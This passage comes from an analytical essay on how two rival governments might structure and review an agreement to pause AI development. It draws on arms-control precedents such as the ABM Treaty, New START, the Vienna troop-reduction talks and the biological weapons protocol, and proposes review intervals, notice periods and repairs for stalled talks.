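|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty (1972) | No limit | Six months | Every five years |
| Intermediate-range missile treaty (1987) | No limit | Six months | None, though either side could call a meeting |
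| New START, on long-range nuclear weapons (2010) | Ten years, with one extension of up to five | Three months | A commission that was to meet twice a year |
| Iran nuclear agreement (2015) | UN provisions ended after ten years | None | Ministers were to meet every two years |

A notice period gives the other side time to prepare before the limits end. It should be longer than the slower side needs to restart, but not so long that a government in a hurry ignores it. Six months would be too long for A, which could build a decisive lead in four. The 60 days in the step plan are twice what B needs to restart. If the technical body confirms a large violation by one side, the other should be able to leave sooner.

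The political scientist Barbara Koremenos argued in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) that states choose fixed terms when they are unsure how an agreement will divide the gains. They can then see how it works and renegotiate. Her main example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries such as Italy and West Germany did not want to give up nuclear weapons forever under an untried arrangement, so the treaty ran for 25 years from 1970, after which its members decided to keep it indefinitely. In a later study of a random sample of treaties, Koremenos found that states tended to choose fixed terms when the future was more uncertain. But renegotiation takes time and effort, and the parties learn little from a short term if they cannot tell whether the agreement or something else caused the results.

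By this reasoning, A and B should agree to a short fixed term, since they can hardly predict who will gain from a pause. But results from only a few months would be too noisy to show whether the deal was fair. The governments could instead reconsider the terms once a year. Every three months, technical staff could update the details that AI progress makes obsolete, such as which chips count and how large a site must be to go on the list. They could change these only within limits the governments had set, so that neither side could use a technical meeting to reopen the whole bargain.

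Five years between reviews, as in the ABM Treaty, would be far too long. If the number of chips needed for a violation falls by two thirds a year, as in the earlier example, a violation that takes 100,000 chips at one review would take about 400 by the next. With quarterly reviews, it would take about 76,000. Three months is also shorter than the four that A would need to build a decisive lead. If progress sped up and A needed only two months, the reviews should come every six weeks. The agreement could cap the interval at three quarters of whichever side's breakout time is shorter.

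A fixed term also means that everything may end on the same date. New START expired in February 2026 because the parties had already used their only extension. To avoid a gap, A and B could agree that the current limits continue for three months after the term ends if they are still negotiating a new one.

### Fifteen years in Vienna

Some talks never produce an agreement that a party could leave. NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact negotiated in Vienna from October 1973 to February 1989 over reducing their armies in Central Europe, but never agreed on any reductions.

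The Warsaw Pact had more troops and at first wanted roughly equal cuts, which would have preserved its advantage. NATO wanted both sides to come down to a common ceiling of about 700,000 ground troops. The Warsaw Pact accepted the ceiling in 1978, but by then the two sides were arguing about how many troops it had. In 1976 it had declared 805,000 ground troops in the area, and NATO thought the true figure was roughly 150,000 higher. Under the ceiling, the Warsaw Pact had to remove 105,000 soldiers by its own count but about 255,000 by NATO's, and accepting NATO's count also meant admitting that it had given false figures.

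In December 1985 NATO offered to begin with small American and Soviet withdrawals before the two sides agreed on troop totals, but it wanted up to 30 inspections a year in return. The Warsaw Pact would not accept the inspections, so the disagreement over totals cannot have been the only obstacle. Neither alliance badly needed a deal. The United States had entered the talks partly to discourage Congress from bringing American troops home without Soviet concessions in return.

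Events outside the talks broke the deadlock. Gorbachev wanted to spend less on the army, and in December 1988 he announced that he would cut it by 500,000 soldiers, whatever NATO did. New negotiations opened in March 1989, covering Europe from the Atlantic to the Urals. They aimed mainly to limit tanks, artillery, aircraft and other equipment, which is easier to count than soldiers. The two alliances signed a treaty in November 1990. Shifting the focus from soldiers to equipment helped, but it probably would not have been enough without the change in Soviet policy.

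If A and B cannot agree on how many chips B has, they could start with a limit that doesn't depend on the total, such as each switching off the same number of large sites. They could also let the joint technical body count the chips before they choose a formula, because once each side knows what share of its declared chips it would have to give up, it has a reason to undercount.

### The biological weapons protocol

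The 1972 convention banning biological weapons has no inspection system. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would add declarations and visits to laboratories and factories. After six years, the chairman produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. In July 2001 the United States rejected both the text and the whole approach. It said the protocol would not catch cheats, because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons, and that visits would expose the secrets of its biodefence programme and its drug companies.

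This is the conflict between openness and security that Coe and Vaynman describe, and better drafting could not have removed it. Other governments also had objections. Some developing countries, for instance, wanted looser controls on exports of biological technology, and the American refusal may have spared them from rejecting the text themselves. Because the negotiators worked by consensus, the others could not adopt the text without the United States.

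Nothing broke this deadlock. That December the United States tried to end the negotiating group's mandate, and the members suspended their conference for a year to keep it from collapsing. They then agreed on annual meetings about narrower subjects, such as national laws and disease surveillance. These meetings kept governments in contact but did not subject any country to inspections. The members did not set up another group to discuss verification until 2022.

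When rivals cannot agree on a number, counting in a different unit or getting an independent count might help. When one side believes that any effective check would harm it more than cheating by others would, the parties should negotiate something less intrusive while engineers work on better checks. The others can find out which problem they face by offering the reluctant side what it says it needs, as NATO did in 1985. If that side then raises another objection, the stated obstacle was probably not the main one.

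### Warning signs and repairs

Talks often show signs of trouble before they fail. The repairs suggested below for A and B will work only if both governments still want a deal.

| Warning sign | Earlier case | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed baseline data | Troop counts in Vienna | Have the joint technical body count a sample of sites, and begin with limits that don't depend on the total |
| Widening agenda | Moscow's attempt to trade the Krasnoyarsk radar for a promise on missile defence | Give each complaint its own file and deadline, and put new subjects on a list for the yearly review |
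| Lapsed meetings | The missile treaty's commission, which did not take up the American complaint until late 2016 | Fix the dates a year ahead, let either side call a meeting within a week, and treat absence as a failure to reply |
| New sanctions in mid-round | American "maximum pressure" on Iran during the talks of 2025 | Require two weeks' warning, and use them to discuss whether the measure affects the deal |
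| Leaks | Press stories before the commission's special session in 1975 | Issue a short joint statement that an inquiry is open, and finish it on schedule |
| Change of government | The American withdrawal from the Iran agreement in 2018 | Brief opposition leaders early, and ask the new government to keep the current limits for 90 days while it studies the compliance record |
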